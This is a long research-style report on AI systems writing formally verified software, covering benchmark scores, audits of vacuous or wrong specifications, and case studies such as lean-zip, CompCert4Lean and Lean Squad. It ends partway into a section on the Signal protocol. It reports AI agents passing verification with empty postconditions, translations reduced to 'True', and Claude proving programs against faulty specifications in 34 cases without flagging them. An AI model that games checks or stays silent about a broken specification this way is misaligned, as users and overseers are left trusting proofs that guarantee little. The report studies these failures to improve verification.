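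Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 23 of VERINA's 189 tasks, which means those tasks can't be proved as stated. Axiom's 187 must therefore include disproofs, unless Axiom used a corrected version of the benchmark. (The same applies to CoCo-Prover's 100%, reported in the previous section.) Harmonic, a rival company that also started with mathematics, reached its 96.8% with 160 proofs and 23 disproofs, according to Ganguly and colleagues. If Madrona's figure is for VERINA, as it seems to be, at least one leading alternative scored far above 12%.

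Even if the score is right, it doesn't show that mathematical training produced it. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes the prover as a "multi-agent ensemble", and EasyProver shows that a group of agents running a general model can do equally well on VERINA. The system was also very likely trained on code, because Lean proofs are written in a programming language. If any model in the ensemble started out as an ordinary language model, it was probably trained on a lot of Python too.

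A proper test would start with three copies of one model. Researchers would train the first on mathematical proofs and the second on an equal number of proofs about programs, and give the third no extra training. They would then run all three in the same system, with the same budget, on unpublished software tasks. If the first copy beat the third, mathematical training would have transferred. Comparing the first copy with the second would show whether training on programs works better. Axiom could run an easier version by repeating the VERINA test with a general model in place of its trained ones.

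### Shared libraries and shared tools

SampCert, the verified noise generator, is still the best example of software that depends on Mathlib's more advanced theorems, such as those in Fourier analysis, which most programs don't need. The `filterlist` proof also uses the library, but only elementary facts about counting and filtering lists. Li and colleagues argue that code verification has nothing comparable to Mathlib, because each program has its own definitions. Programs do differ in this way, but they also have a lot in common, including machine arithmetic, arrays and sorting. A library about those would help many more projects than adding another branch of mathematics to Mathlib would, except in areas such as cryptography and privacy, where the specification is itself mathematical.

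The case that mathematics and software verification share tools is stronger. Everyone who uses Lean relies on the same kernel, and EasyProver checks both its mathematical proofs and its proofs about programs with the same tool, comparator. Some companies also release tools that they built for mathematics. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins (2026) describe AXLE, a service for checking and editing Lean proofs that Axiom used in training its models and solving the Putnam problems. Anyone can now use AXLE, including people who verify software.

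Search methods transfer as well, and here researchers have compared the same model with and without the method. Humanize, a proving system that has solved all of PutnamBench, runs on top of coding agents such as Codex. Yao and colleagues tested it on software against ordinary coding agents:

| Model | VERINA, coding agent | VERINA, Humanize | AlgoVeri, coding agent | AlgoVeri, Humanize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
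| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.3% | 98.9% | 67.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.8% | 95.2% | 71.4% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.2% | 73.5% | 79.2% | 66.2% |

Humanize also did better on CLEVER with all three models, which makes eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, DeepSeek on AlgoVeri, it did much worse, and Yao and colleagues don't explain why. The experiment by Li and colleagues also supports shared tooling, because planning lemmas first improved results and provers for mathematics already used that approach. Both experiments hold the model fixed, but none of the comparisons involving mathematics-trained provers do. Shared tooling therefore has the best evidence of the three routes.

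The contribution of any single tactic is harder to determine. Li and colleagues recommend `grind` first in their prompt for proving lemmas, but they didn't test the system without it. They also class it as a tactic for programs more than for mathematics, so any benefit from `grind` may carry over from software to mathematics as much as from mathematics to software.

### Whether specialized mathematical training is still needed

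On these benchmarks, a separate prover trained on mathematics no longer seems necessary. General models have overtaken the mathematics-trained provers that Li and colleagues tested, and even on PutnamBench, a mathematics benchmark, EasyProver does nearly as well as any published system. Low cost is also a weaker reason to train a small specialized model than it used to be, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, solved all of VERINA inside CoCo-Prover. Li and colleagues give no costs for Goedel-Code-Prover to compare.

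Training on mathematics may still have helped make the general models good at this. Anthropic presumably trained Fable 5 on a lot of mathematics, including Lean proofs, and a lot of code, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributed. Ganguly and colleagues also didn't run Fable 5 without the rest of EasyProver, so it's unclear how much the rest of the system contributed.

Specialized training could still help with tasks like those in AEGIS, which the general model often fails. Given Bakšys and colleagues' results with Dafny, training on proofs about programs seems more likely to help there than training on mathematics. A shortage of examples has held back this kind of training, since verified programs are much rarer than formal mathematics. AEGIS can generate new tasks automatically, and Ganguly and colleagues suggest using them for reinforcement learning but haven't yet tried it.

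## Audits of AI-written specifications

A checker can confirm that a proof of an AEGIS statement is valid, but not that the AI-written statement matches what a user would have wanted. Some specifications, which researchers call vacuous, are so weak or so contradictory that a useless program meets them.

### How a wrong program passes the checker

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a model writes this in Dafny:

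```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no element be larger than a later one. The method ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements to be out of order. The postcondition is therefore true, and the program passes verification.

The specification doesn't require the output to have the same elements as the input, and adding this requirement takes some care. The table shows which outputs four versions of the specification allow when the input is [3, 1, 3].

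| What the specification requires | [1, 3, 3] | [] | [0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| In order, same length | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| In order, same length, same set of values | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
| In order, same elements, counting repeats | Allowed | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

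In Dafny, the last version needs only one more line, `ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)`. (A multiset ignores order but counts repeats.)

A contradictory precondition is worse. Suppose a function needs a list of length n whose first element is the smallest, and the model writes

n > 0 ∧ ∀i. 0 ≤ i < n ⇒ xs[i] > xs[0].

The precondition should have used ≥ instead of >. When i = 0, it requires xs[0] > xs[0], so no list satisfies it. With no valid inputs, every program meets every postcondition, even 0 = 1. Dafny requires a proof of the precondition when another verified function calls this one, which will expose the mistake, but the mistake can go unnoticed if only unverified code calls the function.

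Shuvendu Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a user wants into a specification. Two measures describe how well this has been done. I(x, y) means that the user would accept output y for input x, and S(x, y) means that the specification allows it.

- Soundness: I(x, y) ⇒ S(x, y). The specification allows every output the user would accept.
- Completeness: S(x, y) ⇒ I(x, y). The specification rules out every output the user would reject.

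The specification that only requires ordered output is sound but incomplete. People often notice an unsound specification because it rules out correct programs and the prover gets stuck. An incomplete one makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. Neither measure can be calculated exactly, because the intent I exists only in the user's head, so researchers estimate both from examples with known answers.

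### Proofs with no postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three ways in which AI-written verified code can fail:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts the proof, but the program's postconditions don't refer to the specification.
- The postconditions refer to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user asked for.

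Their example is a method that should return the largest number in a list. The model might write a correct definition of "maximum" in one file and a method with no `ensures` line in another. Dafny then accepts the method without checking it against the definition. Or the `ensures` line might use a definition that requires only that the result isn't negative. A method that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] would then pass.

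To measure how often the postcondition is missing, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 system by Yue Chen Li, Stefan Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each problem in three sets of Python exercises. They then checked automatically whether each accepted program had any postconditions, and whether any of those used a definition from the specification file.

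| Exercises | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition uses the specification | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

The figure of roughly 2% of programs using the specification exaggerates the problem. A good postcondition such as `ensures r == 2 * x` fails the check because it doesn't mention a separate definition, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. It matters more that about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they terminate and never do anything illegal, such as reading outside an array. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92% of the attempts, but only 55% passed the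 tests.

The prompt is probably the main reason. It includes an example that has no postcondition and puts the expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a model leaves out a postcondition when asked for one, but it does show that a 99% acceptance rate can mean almost nothing.

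### How often the specification is wrong

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Rust. VCG rejects any program whose postconditions don't use the specification. On MBPP-Rust, a set of short exercises, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs in 2,080 attempts, and 124 of these (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On LeetCode problems from the benchmark VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. These failures could come from incomplete specifications, bad translations or wrong tests, and nobody sorted them by cause.

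The other 1,316 VeriContest programs were verified and passed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues then audited their specifications. They checked each precondition against a reference, and turned each postcondition into a runnable function to see whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed every check. In most cases, the model had proved a correct program against a specification that was wrong somewhere.

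People make these mistakes too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the 161 human-written reference specifications in CLEVER. They gave the English description of each problem to three AI agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If the agent decided this was impossible, it had to explain whether one of the specifications was wrong or both were reasonable readings of the English.

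The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The verdicts came from Claude's runs, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. They sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted them all. The other two models didn't contribute to the verdicts, but between them they flagged 77 of the 81 entries with a faulty specification or helper definition, so the findings are unlikely to be peculiar to one model.

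In 48 of the 80 problems, the author made a mistake in writing the Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "implies". In the linear search from the first section, the not-found clause is "if j is a position in the array, then xs[j] ≠ key". With "and" instead, it would require every number j to be a position in the array, which is impossible. Another 12 problems had missing parentheses, which changed the meaning of the formula. In 21 problems, the author misinterpreted the English.

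Claude's specifications had far fewer errors. With a minimal prompt, the audit found Claude's specification at fault in 10 of the 161 problems. With guidelines, example inputs and test cases, that fell to 2. This doesn't establish that Claude writes better specifications than people do, because Claude was judging its own work. The CLEVER team confirmed the errors in its own specifications but not the quality of Claude's. The HumanEval problems are also short and well known. With the minimal prompt, Claude's most common mistake was to leave out a requirement, which is the mistake a prover is least likely to expose.

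When Claude had to write programs and prove them correct against CLEVER's reference specifications, it reported an error in only 44 of the 81 faulty entries. For another 34, it produced a program with a valid proof and didn't report the error. These 34 included 13 of the 17 entries in which the error made the specification weaker, but only 21 of the other 64.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three models annotate 303 C functions. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory each function may use, and it needs a lot of annotation. The models could also change the code and the contract (the precondition and postcondition). Each function came in three versions, one with its behaviour described in English and two with a formal contract, which made 2,727 outputs. At least two of the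 researchers manually compared every output with the original.

| What the model started from | Outputs | Contract equivalent | Stronger | Weaker | Changed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 909 | 71% | 11% | 13% | 5% |
| Formal contract | 1,818 | 95% | 2% | 0.1% | 3% |

Fan and colleagues found that models rarely weakened existing contracts, but produced weakened ones in one case in eight when writing them from English descriptions. Only 31.4% of the outputs passed VeriFast, and the researchers don't report how many of those had weakened contracts. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all long out of date, so newer ones would probably do better.

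### Ways to check a specification

The fastest check is the automatic one that Vempaty and colleagues used to find missing postconditions, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. It can't detect a bad definition, even one that is true of everything.

Testing a specification on known correct and incorrect outputs catches many of these. In the sorting example, the output [] exposes the first version and [0, 0, 0] exposes the second. But the third version passes both tests and still allows the incorrect output [1, 1, 3]. Testing finds only the gaps that a person or random generator happens to try. The tests that Feng and colleagues ran flagged 18 of CLEVER's specifications, compared with 80 in the later audit.

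The same idea works with whole programs. Google DeepMind put two old bugs back into a copy of the Signal messaging code, and its system proved both versions insecure, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Mutation does this on a larger scale. A tool makes many small changes to a verified program, such as replacing < with ≤ or deleting a line, and tries to verify each altered version. If one still passes, either the change didn't affect the program's behaviour or the specification doesn't cover the behaviour that changed. For example, a sorting program could lose the line that adds the last element and still pass the ordered-output specification.

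When an altered program fails to verify, the reason may only be that the old proof doesn't fit the new code. A proof that the altered program violates the specification, like the ones DeepMind obtained, is much better evidence that the specification is good. Mutation also can't detect a misunderstanding of what the user wanted if it appears in both the program and the specification. If the user wanted the largest number first and both put the smallest first, the altered versions will still fail and the specification will look excellent.

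Proving that a specification is satisfiable rules out contradictions. The author must give at least one input that meets the precondition, which is impossible for the faulty "smallest first" condition above. If a program provably finishes and meets the postcondition, then the postcondition is satisfiable for the inputs that meet the precondition. This check is usually easy and well worth doing, but the sorting method that returns an empty list passes it.

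Comparing two independently written specifications can catch both weak and contradictory ones, and it found most of the errors in CLEVER. It is also cheap. In the audit, the median cost with Claude was $0.25 for writing a specification or a program and $1.17 for attempting a proof. The comparison has to be set up carefully, though. CLEVER's test asks for a proof that

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x)),

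where f is a program, x an input, and P and Q the two specifications. In words, exactly the same programs meet both. But if no program can meet either one, both sides are false for every f and the theorem is true. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing P and Q separately for each program and input, or requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

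Two specifications can also contain the same mistake. In three cases, a model's specification had the same error as the reference, so the two were proved equivalent. In two others, both specifications relied on the same faulty helper definition. Sometimes the specifications differ because the request was ambiguous. One CLEVER problem requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. The audit found 13 entries for which the models' valid readings never matched the reference. A benchmark counts these mismatches as failures, but they are useful to someone commissioning software because they show which question to ask the user.

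### Can people review the specification instead?

The argument for accepting AI-written programs assumes that somebody can read the specification, which should be much shorter than the code and the proof, as it is in an example from the VeriFast study. The function `append_tail`, which adds a number to the end of a linked list, has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of annotation to help the verifier. Its contract is only two lines, plus a definition of a list that doesn't loop back on itself.

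But the contract is short partly because it requires only that the function be given such a list and return one. A function that returned the list unchanged, without adding the number, would satisfy it. The English description that Fan and colleagues gave the models has the same gap, so a reviewer could mark a specification "equivalent" even if it left out the function's whole purpose.

The company Theorem thinks some projects don't need this kind of review. Its *lf-lean* describes software that generated the specifications for 1,276 translations from Rocq to Lean, and claims, "No human judgment was needed to define “correct” for each case." This is plausible for translation, because the original text already determines what the new version should say, but a new program has no such original.

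June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, are more worried. They warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may get a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. Klein was the lead author of the 2014 seL4 paper discussed earlier. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post by people who work in formal methods, broadly agrees that verification is a good use for AI, but objects that much of the discussion "incorrectly presumes formal = slopless". Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use a program. Reviewers therefore can't be expected to notice that a requirement is missing if nobody has thought of it.

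The two sides agree that a person should read the specification, and disagree mainly about how much this will achieve. Some teams already depend on human review. Experts reviewed every specification in DeepMind's work on Signal. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving which language model produced a given reply, comes with a paper, a protocol proved correct in Lean, and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that the three agree, so somebody has to read the Lean statements by hand to check, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

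The audits give some reason to side with Andronick and Klein. People wrote CLEVER's specifications, and half were wrong. The reviewers in the VeriFast study knew the tool well but often disagreed at first about whether a contract had changed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.38, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for whether the C code had changed. The English descriptions caused most of the disagreements, more than 275. Specifications may be quicker to read than code, but in this study they were harder to read correctly.

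Review can still be useful. It is much easier when reviewers also have a second specification to compare with the first, or a list of wrong outputs that the first allows, and AI can produce both with little effort. None of these studies measured how much such aids help. Researchers could test this directly by planting known errors in AI-written specifications and counting how many of them reviewers find with and without the aids.

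## Case reports of AI-built verified programs

Several of the largest verified programs that AI systems have built are ports, in which agents rewrite existing software in another language. The original software provides a specification and sometimes proofs as well. New software starts with neither, so a successful port is only weak evidence that AI can verify a program nobody has written before.

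### lean-zip and the round-trip theorem

The C library zlib compresses data inside a vast number of other programs. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organization that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude convert it to Lean. De Moura describes the project, now called lean-zip, in an essay, *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. He reports that Claude had no special training in theorem proving and that Morrison gave it little guidance and no special tools. The work had four steps:

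1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, including DEFLATE, the compression algorithm at its core.
2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude proved theorems about the Lean version.
4. Work began on a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The main theorem is that decompression recovers the original data. For any compression level ℓ and any data d of fewer than 2³⁰ bytes (one gibibyte),

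decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d),

where "ok" means that the decompressor returned d without reporting an error. Claude proved similar theorems for raw DEFLATE data and for the gzip format.

The size condition comes from the way Lean handles recursion, not from compression. Lean normally accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it stops, and programmers often provide one by giving the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down with every call. They then have to show that the fuel never runs out too early, which is easier if the input size is limited. De Moura says that Claude chose a limit big enough to finish the proof and that a human engineer would probably have removed it. The theorem doesn't cover files above the limit, though the program may well work on them.

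The round-trip theorem is weaker than it looks. A compressor that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that does the same, would satisfy it. So would a pair with matching mistakes, even if no other zlib program could read its files. The evidence that lean-zip is compatible with zlib therefore comes mainly from the tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tried. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a specially crafted file. A later section covers what happened when an AI agent tested lean-zip on such files.

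De Moura concludes that the barrier to verified software has shifted from AI capability to the quality of the verification platform. A single success can't establish this, and he develops such a platform himself. He points out that zlib has a clear written standard and is simpler than a database or a distributed system. He doesn't say how long the conversion took or what it cost.

### CompCert4Lean: porting a compiler with its proofs

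*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes porting 149,038 lines of CompCert, a verified C compiler (Leroy, 2009), from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One of the researchers directed many agents, which ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. The incomplete logs record 83.5 billion tokens, over 99% of them text that the agents read.

The final theorem is the same as CompCert's. If the compiler turns a C program into an assembly program, and the C program has no undefined behavior, then the C program allows every observable behavior of the assembly program. The proof runs from parsed C code to assembly code, so it doesn't cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. The port also adds an unverified component that passes data between the Lean code and the parts it reuses from CompCert.

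The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and other agents then compared the translations with the Rocq originals. The first comparison found that 1,091 statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. The build hadn't revealed this, partly because the main file didn't import any of the translated files, so Lean had never compiled them together. Reviewing and repairing the definitions and statements took 59% of the recorded tokens, while the main round of proving took 27%.

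The agents found some errors only when they tried to write the proofs. They could not prove four statements about floating-point numbers, and eventually proved them false. A faulty conversion in the Lean version was turning the number 1.0 into 0.

Nobody has proved that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones. Wang and colleagues ran both compilers on 18,807 programs with optimization on and got identical intermediate code at all nine stages they compared. This is excellent evidence that the agents translated those parts of the compiler correctly, but it doesn't test the Lean definition of the C language, on which the theorem also depends. If that definition wrongly classed some programs as undefined, the theorem would not cover them, and every test would still pass. Only the reviews protect against this kind of mistake. In the last full review of the list of theorems to prove, 25 of the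 166 units had no accepted result. After a smaller repair and recheck, the expert waived some of the planned final checks.

### How much the existing proofs helped

The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages, mostly to organize the work, and only three gave technical direction. The agents were less independent than this suggests, because they also had the Rocq proofs, which contain a great deal of technical direction. For each stage of the compiler, these proofs define a relation between the program before and after that stage, and show that it holds at every step. Finding such a relation, like finding a loop invariant, is often the hardest part of a proof.

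The agents still couldn't copy the proofs line by line. CompCert treats an infinite sequence of events as data, which Lean doesn't support directly, so the agents represented it as a function from positions to events. They also had to prove new lemmas about rounding, because a short Rocq proof that adding a floating-point number to itself is the same as doubling it used a library that Lean lacks. Wang and colleagues also cite the ITPEval benchmark, in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 5.2% of its first attempts to translate a proof between proof assistants.

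Wang and colleagues didn't try the port without the Rocq proofs, so nobody knows how much longer it would have taken. The six weeks are better compared with another port. Iris, a Rocq framework for proofs about concurrent programs, took a large group of contributors several years to port to Lean, with AI agents joining only near the end. The three person-years that the first CompCert took would be a misleading comparison, since Leroy's team had to invent the proofs.

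A later experiment tested the agents on proofs they couldn't simply adapt. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the compiler produce faster programs while preserving the theorem, once in Lean and once in Rocq. In Lean, it designed three new optimizations and proved them correct. One, loop unrolling, copies the body of a loop so that other optimizations can work across several iterations at once. In Rocq, it only adjusted existing optimizations.

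Twenty-nine test programs took 11.7% less time to run when compiled with the Lean compiler than with the original CompCert, and 2.3% less with the Rocq version. This gap overstates Lean's advantage, because the Lean compiler was already 1.8% ahead on the full set of 39 workloads when the experiment started. The agent also let the Lean compiler become 19% slower, compared with 5% for the Rocq compiler, and accepting slower compilation makes it easier to produce faster programs. The experiment also had only one run in each language.

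The experiment is also useful evidence about maintaining old proofs, which took a lot of work for seL4 and AuthV2. The agent had to keep the whole proof valid every time it changed the compiler. In 24 hours it produced 106 versions in Lean and 40 in Rocq that passed the full build and proof check. Many were variants that reused the same proofs, and the final Rocq version differed from the original by only 252 lines. Still, AI may already be able to do most of the proof repair for small changes to a mature Rocq project.

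### lf-lean: proving that a translation is faithful

Theorem's lf-lean project used AI models to translate a textbook, rather than a program, from Rocq into Lean. The models translated the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, which teaches functional programming and proofs about programs, and proved that each translation matched the original. They didn't translate the book's proofs, so a Lean user who wants its theorems still has to prove them.

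To check a translation, a tool first converts the Lean version back into Rocq. The model must then prove that the result is equivalent to the original. For data types, this means finding a function in each direction such that applying one and then the other returns the original value. Theorems need a stricter test, because any two true statements are equivalent by that standard, and `True` would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem's checker therefore requires the two statements to correspond part by part. This should automatically catch the kind of error that turned 1,091 of CompCert4Lean's statements into `True`.

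According to Theorem, the models translated 1,237 of the statements (97%) without human help. Six of the other 39 were very hard and held up the rest. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33. The models translated one statement at a time, after the statements it depended on had been translated. They never succeeded when they tried to translate more than nine dependent statements together.

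Theorem claims that this was more than 350 times faster than verifying the translations by hand, which it estimates would have taken 2.5 person-years. Nobody did the work by hand, so the estimate relies on the median rate from projects such as seL4 and CompCert, about 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year, but textbook statements are probably much easier than an operating system. The 15 hours also leave out the time Theorem's staff spent building the checker and the software that ran the agents. Theorem could reasonably spread that time over many later translations, but only if it reuses the tools.

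### Making programs faster without changing their results

A slow program can serve as the specification for a fast one, as in the Dafny guide's Fibonacci example. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, gave agents a function f and asked for a faster function f′ with a Lean proof that

∀x. f(x) = f′(x).

One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For [3, 1, 4, 2, 5], the answer is 3, because 3, 4, 5 is one of the longest. The original tries both taking and skipping each number, so its work can double with every number added. The agent's version works from the end of the list and stores the best length starting at each position in a table, so its work grows only with the square of the list's length. It ran about 4,500 times faster on the test inputs. The proof was the hard part because the two programs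 track different information. The agent needed a lemma that table lookups always give the same answers as the original's recursive search.

The agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, found faster versions of 156 of the 189 reference programs in VERINA, but only 71 programs became more than 1.25 times as fast. Some of the smallest gains may be timing noise, though Ye and colleagues repeated and paired their measurements to reduce it.

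The next experiment applied the optimization agents to whole applications. Few exist in Lean, so another group of agents first ported 40 programs to Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. The ports passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, but the port of the archiving program 7-Zip passed only 62.7%. The optimization agents worked on 17 of the ports and produced 92 proved rewrites. These made the ported applications about 12% faster on average, much less than the gain in the individual functions, because the applications spent most of their running time in other code.

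The optimized Lean applications were still about seven times slower than the originals. They also keep any mistakes in the ports, because each proof only compares a new Lean function with an old one. The applications are therefore useful for research but poor replacements for the originals. A more practical approach, which Ye and colleagues suggest, would be to optimize Rust code and use Aeneas to translate the original and optimized versions into Lean for the proof. The faster Rust code could then run directly.

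### Algorithms from published papers

Published algorithms are somewhere between ports and new software, because the programs have to be written but mathematicians have usually already defined the right answer. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) covers 37 algorithms, mostly about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). The hardest include the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, which determines whether a graph stays connected when any two of its points are removed.

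Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did most of the writing. Claude first turned a paper's description of the algorithm into pseudocode and a contract, and noted anything ambiguous. A person reviewed both, then locked the contract and every definition it used, because weakening a definition would weaken the contract without changing its text. Claude then wrote the algorithm in both Python and Dafny, tested the Python version on random inputs, and used it to try out loop invariants before attempting a proof.

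These trials catch invariants that are true but too weak to prove. Suppose a loop starts with s = 0 and i = 0, and each pass adds i to s and then adds 1 to i. The claim s ≥ 0 always holds when the program runs. But it can't be proved from one pass to the next on its own, because it allows s = 2 and i = −5, and one pass from there gives s = −3. The proof also needs i ≥ 0. The tool finds such gaps by taking values from a real run, changing them in ways the invariant allows, and running one more pass. Another test removes parts of the invariant to see whether the proof needs them.

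Many of the proofs took between a few hours and a few days. People sometimes changed Claude's strategy when it was stuck, and occasionally suggested a proof technique. Wesselink and colleagues leave out memory management and other low-level details, so their Dafny programs are further from production code than Microsoft's SymCrypt.

The Ethereum Foundation has a similar advantage in its project to verify software that produces cryptographic proofs about Ethereum transactions. Mathematical libraries written in Lean supplied the definitions that the code had to match, whereas most business software has no such definitions. Two AI provers, Harmonic's Aristotle and Logical Intelligence's Aleph, proved properties of selected parts of the existing libraries Plonky3 and RISC Zero, such as their arithmetic and polynomial evaluation.

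### Lean Squad: agents that also write the specifications

In GitHub's Lean Squad, AI agents study an existing codebase, decide what is worth proving, write the specifications and prove the theorems in Lean. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that the agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's flight software.

This is GitHub's account of its own tool, and the bugs the agents found are more impressive than the theorems they proved. A thousand theorems can have little value if most are obvious, and an agent that derives a specification from the code may copy the code's mistakes into it. The autopilot bugs show that the agents avoided this at least sometimes, and an engineer can confirm a bug without trusting the proofs. "Near-zero human labour" also means that almost nobody checked the specifications, so these theorems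 deserve less trust than those about the 37 algorithms, whose contracts a person approved.

The table compares the main projects.

| Project | Source of the specification | Human work and time | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | C library, plus a round-trip property | Little guidance; time not given | Data under 1 GiB survives compression and decompression | Agreement with the C library |
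| CompCert4Lean | Verified compiler in Rocq | One expert for six weeks | Compilation preserves a program's behaviour | Agreement with the Rocq version; parser, assembler and linker |
| lf-lean | Textbook in Rocq | 15 hours, plus building the tools | Each Lean statement matches the Rocq one | The textbook's own theorems |
| Verified optimization | Existing Lean functions, some ported from other languages | Designing the agents and experiments | The faster function gives the same results | Agreement between the ports and the originals |
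| Dafny algorithms | Published papers and standard definitions | Approving contracts and guiding proofs; often hours to days | Each program meets its contract | Low-level implementation details |
| Lean Squad | Written by the agents | Almost none, according to GitHub | Over 1,200 theorems | Whether the specifications are what users want |

### The failures that nobody reports

People rarely write articles about software they failed to verify. If 50 teams tried to convert a library like zlib and three succeeded, readers might hear about only the three successes. The projects above therefore show what AI can do in favourable conditions, but not how often a new attempt would succeed. Experiments with a fixed list of tasks, such as those on AEGIS and Vero, give a better estimate of the success rate, and their results are more mixed.

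Selection can also happen within a project. All 92 rewrites that Ye and colleagues report for the ported applications were faster than the functions they replaced, but the agents chose which functions to work on, and only faster rewrites counted as successes. On VERINA, where the agents had to try all 189 programs, they failed to improve 33.

The people involved also had unusual expertise. Morrison works on Lean for a living, and an expert directed the CompCert port. They would have known when an agent was stuck or had proved the wrong thing, which an ordinary software team might miss. Counting only the final, successful run also understates the cost. Wang and colleagues rightly include retries and failed attempts in their token count.

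A company's results would be far more informative if it published a list of programs before its agents started work, then reported the cost, human hours and outcome for each one. It would also help if some of the programs had no existing version to copy and some of the engineers had never used a proof assistant.

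## Three efforts to verify the Signal protocol

Three groups have worked on verifying the encryption behind the messaging app Signal, so their approaches are easier to compare than those in the previous section. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use the Signal protocol, and Signal's implementation is a Rust library called libsignal. Signal Shot is a public project to verify the protocol and the Rust code in Lean. A group led from Stanford had an AI system rebuild the proof of an arithmetic library that Signal uses. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved security properties of compiled machine code.

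### What the protocol promises

The Signal protocol is designed so that only the sender and recipient can read a message, and each can be sure who the other is. Someone who copies the keys from a phone can't read earlier messages, and after a while can't read new ones either.

A conversation starts with a handshake called PQXDH. As Libnanews' *Signal* explains, it lets two people agree on a secret even if one of them is offline, provided that person has left the necessary information on a server. After that, a mechanism called a ratchet keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, the phone takes its current secret cᵢ and computes

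(kᵢ, cᵢ₊₁) = KDF(cᵢ),

where kᵢ encrypts message number i, and KDF is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The phone then deletes cᵢ and kᵢ. A thief who copies c₅ can compute k₅, k₆ and so on, but not k₄. This protection of past messages is forward secrecy.

The two phones regularly agree on a fresh secret and mix it into the chain to lock the thief out again. This is called post-compromise security, and it fails if the thief still has access to the phone. The latest version, the Triple Ratchet, adds a component designed to resist quantum computers.

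Researchers have been able to verify the Signal protocol's design for years. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) describes a tool that takes minutes to check a model of an earlier Signal handshake and ratchet against an active attacker. The tool's developer says he analysed a similar model with another tool in 2016.

But in such a model, the phone always deletes c₄. If the actual program leaves a copy in memory, a thief can compute k₄ and read an old message, even though the proof about the design is still valid. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* lists other small mistakes that can make an implementation of a sound design insecure, such as an arithmetic error or a missing bounds check.

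### Signal Shot

Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO (the organization that develops Lean) launched Signal Shot in April 2026. The Lean FRO (2026) calls it a "public moonshot" to verify both the protocol and its Rust implementation.

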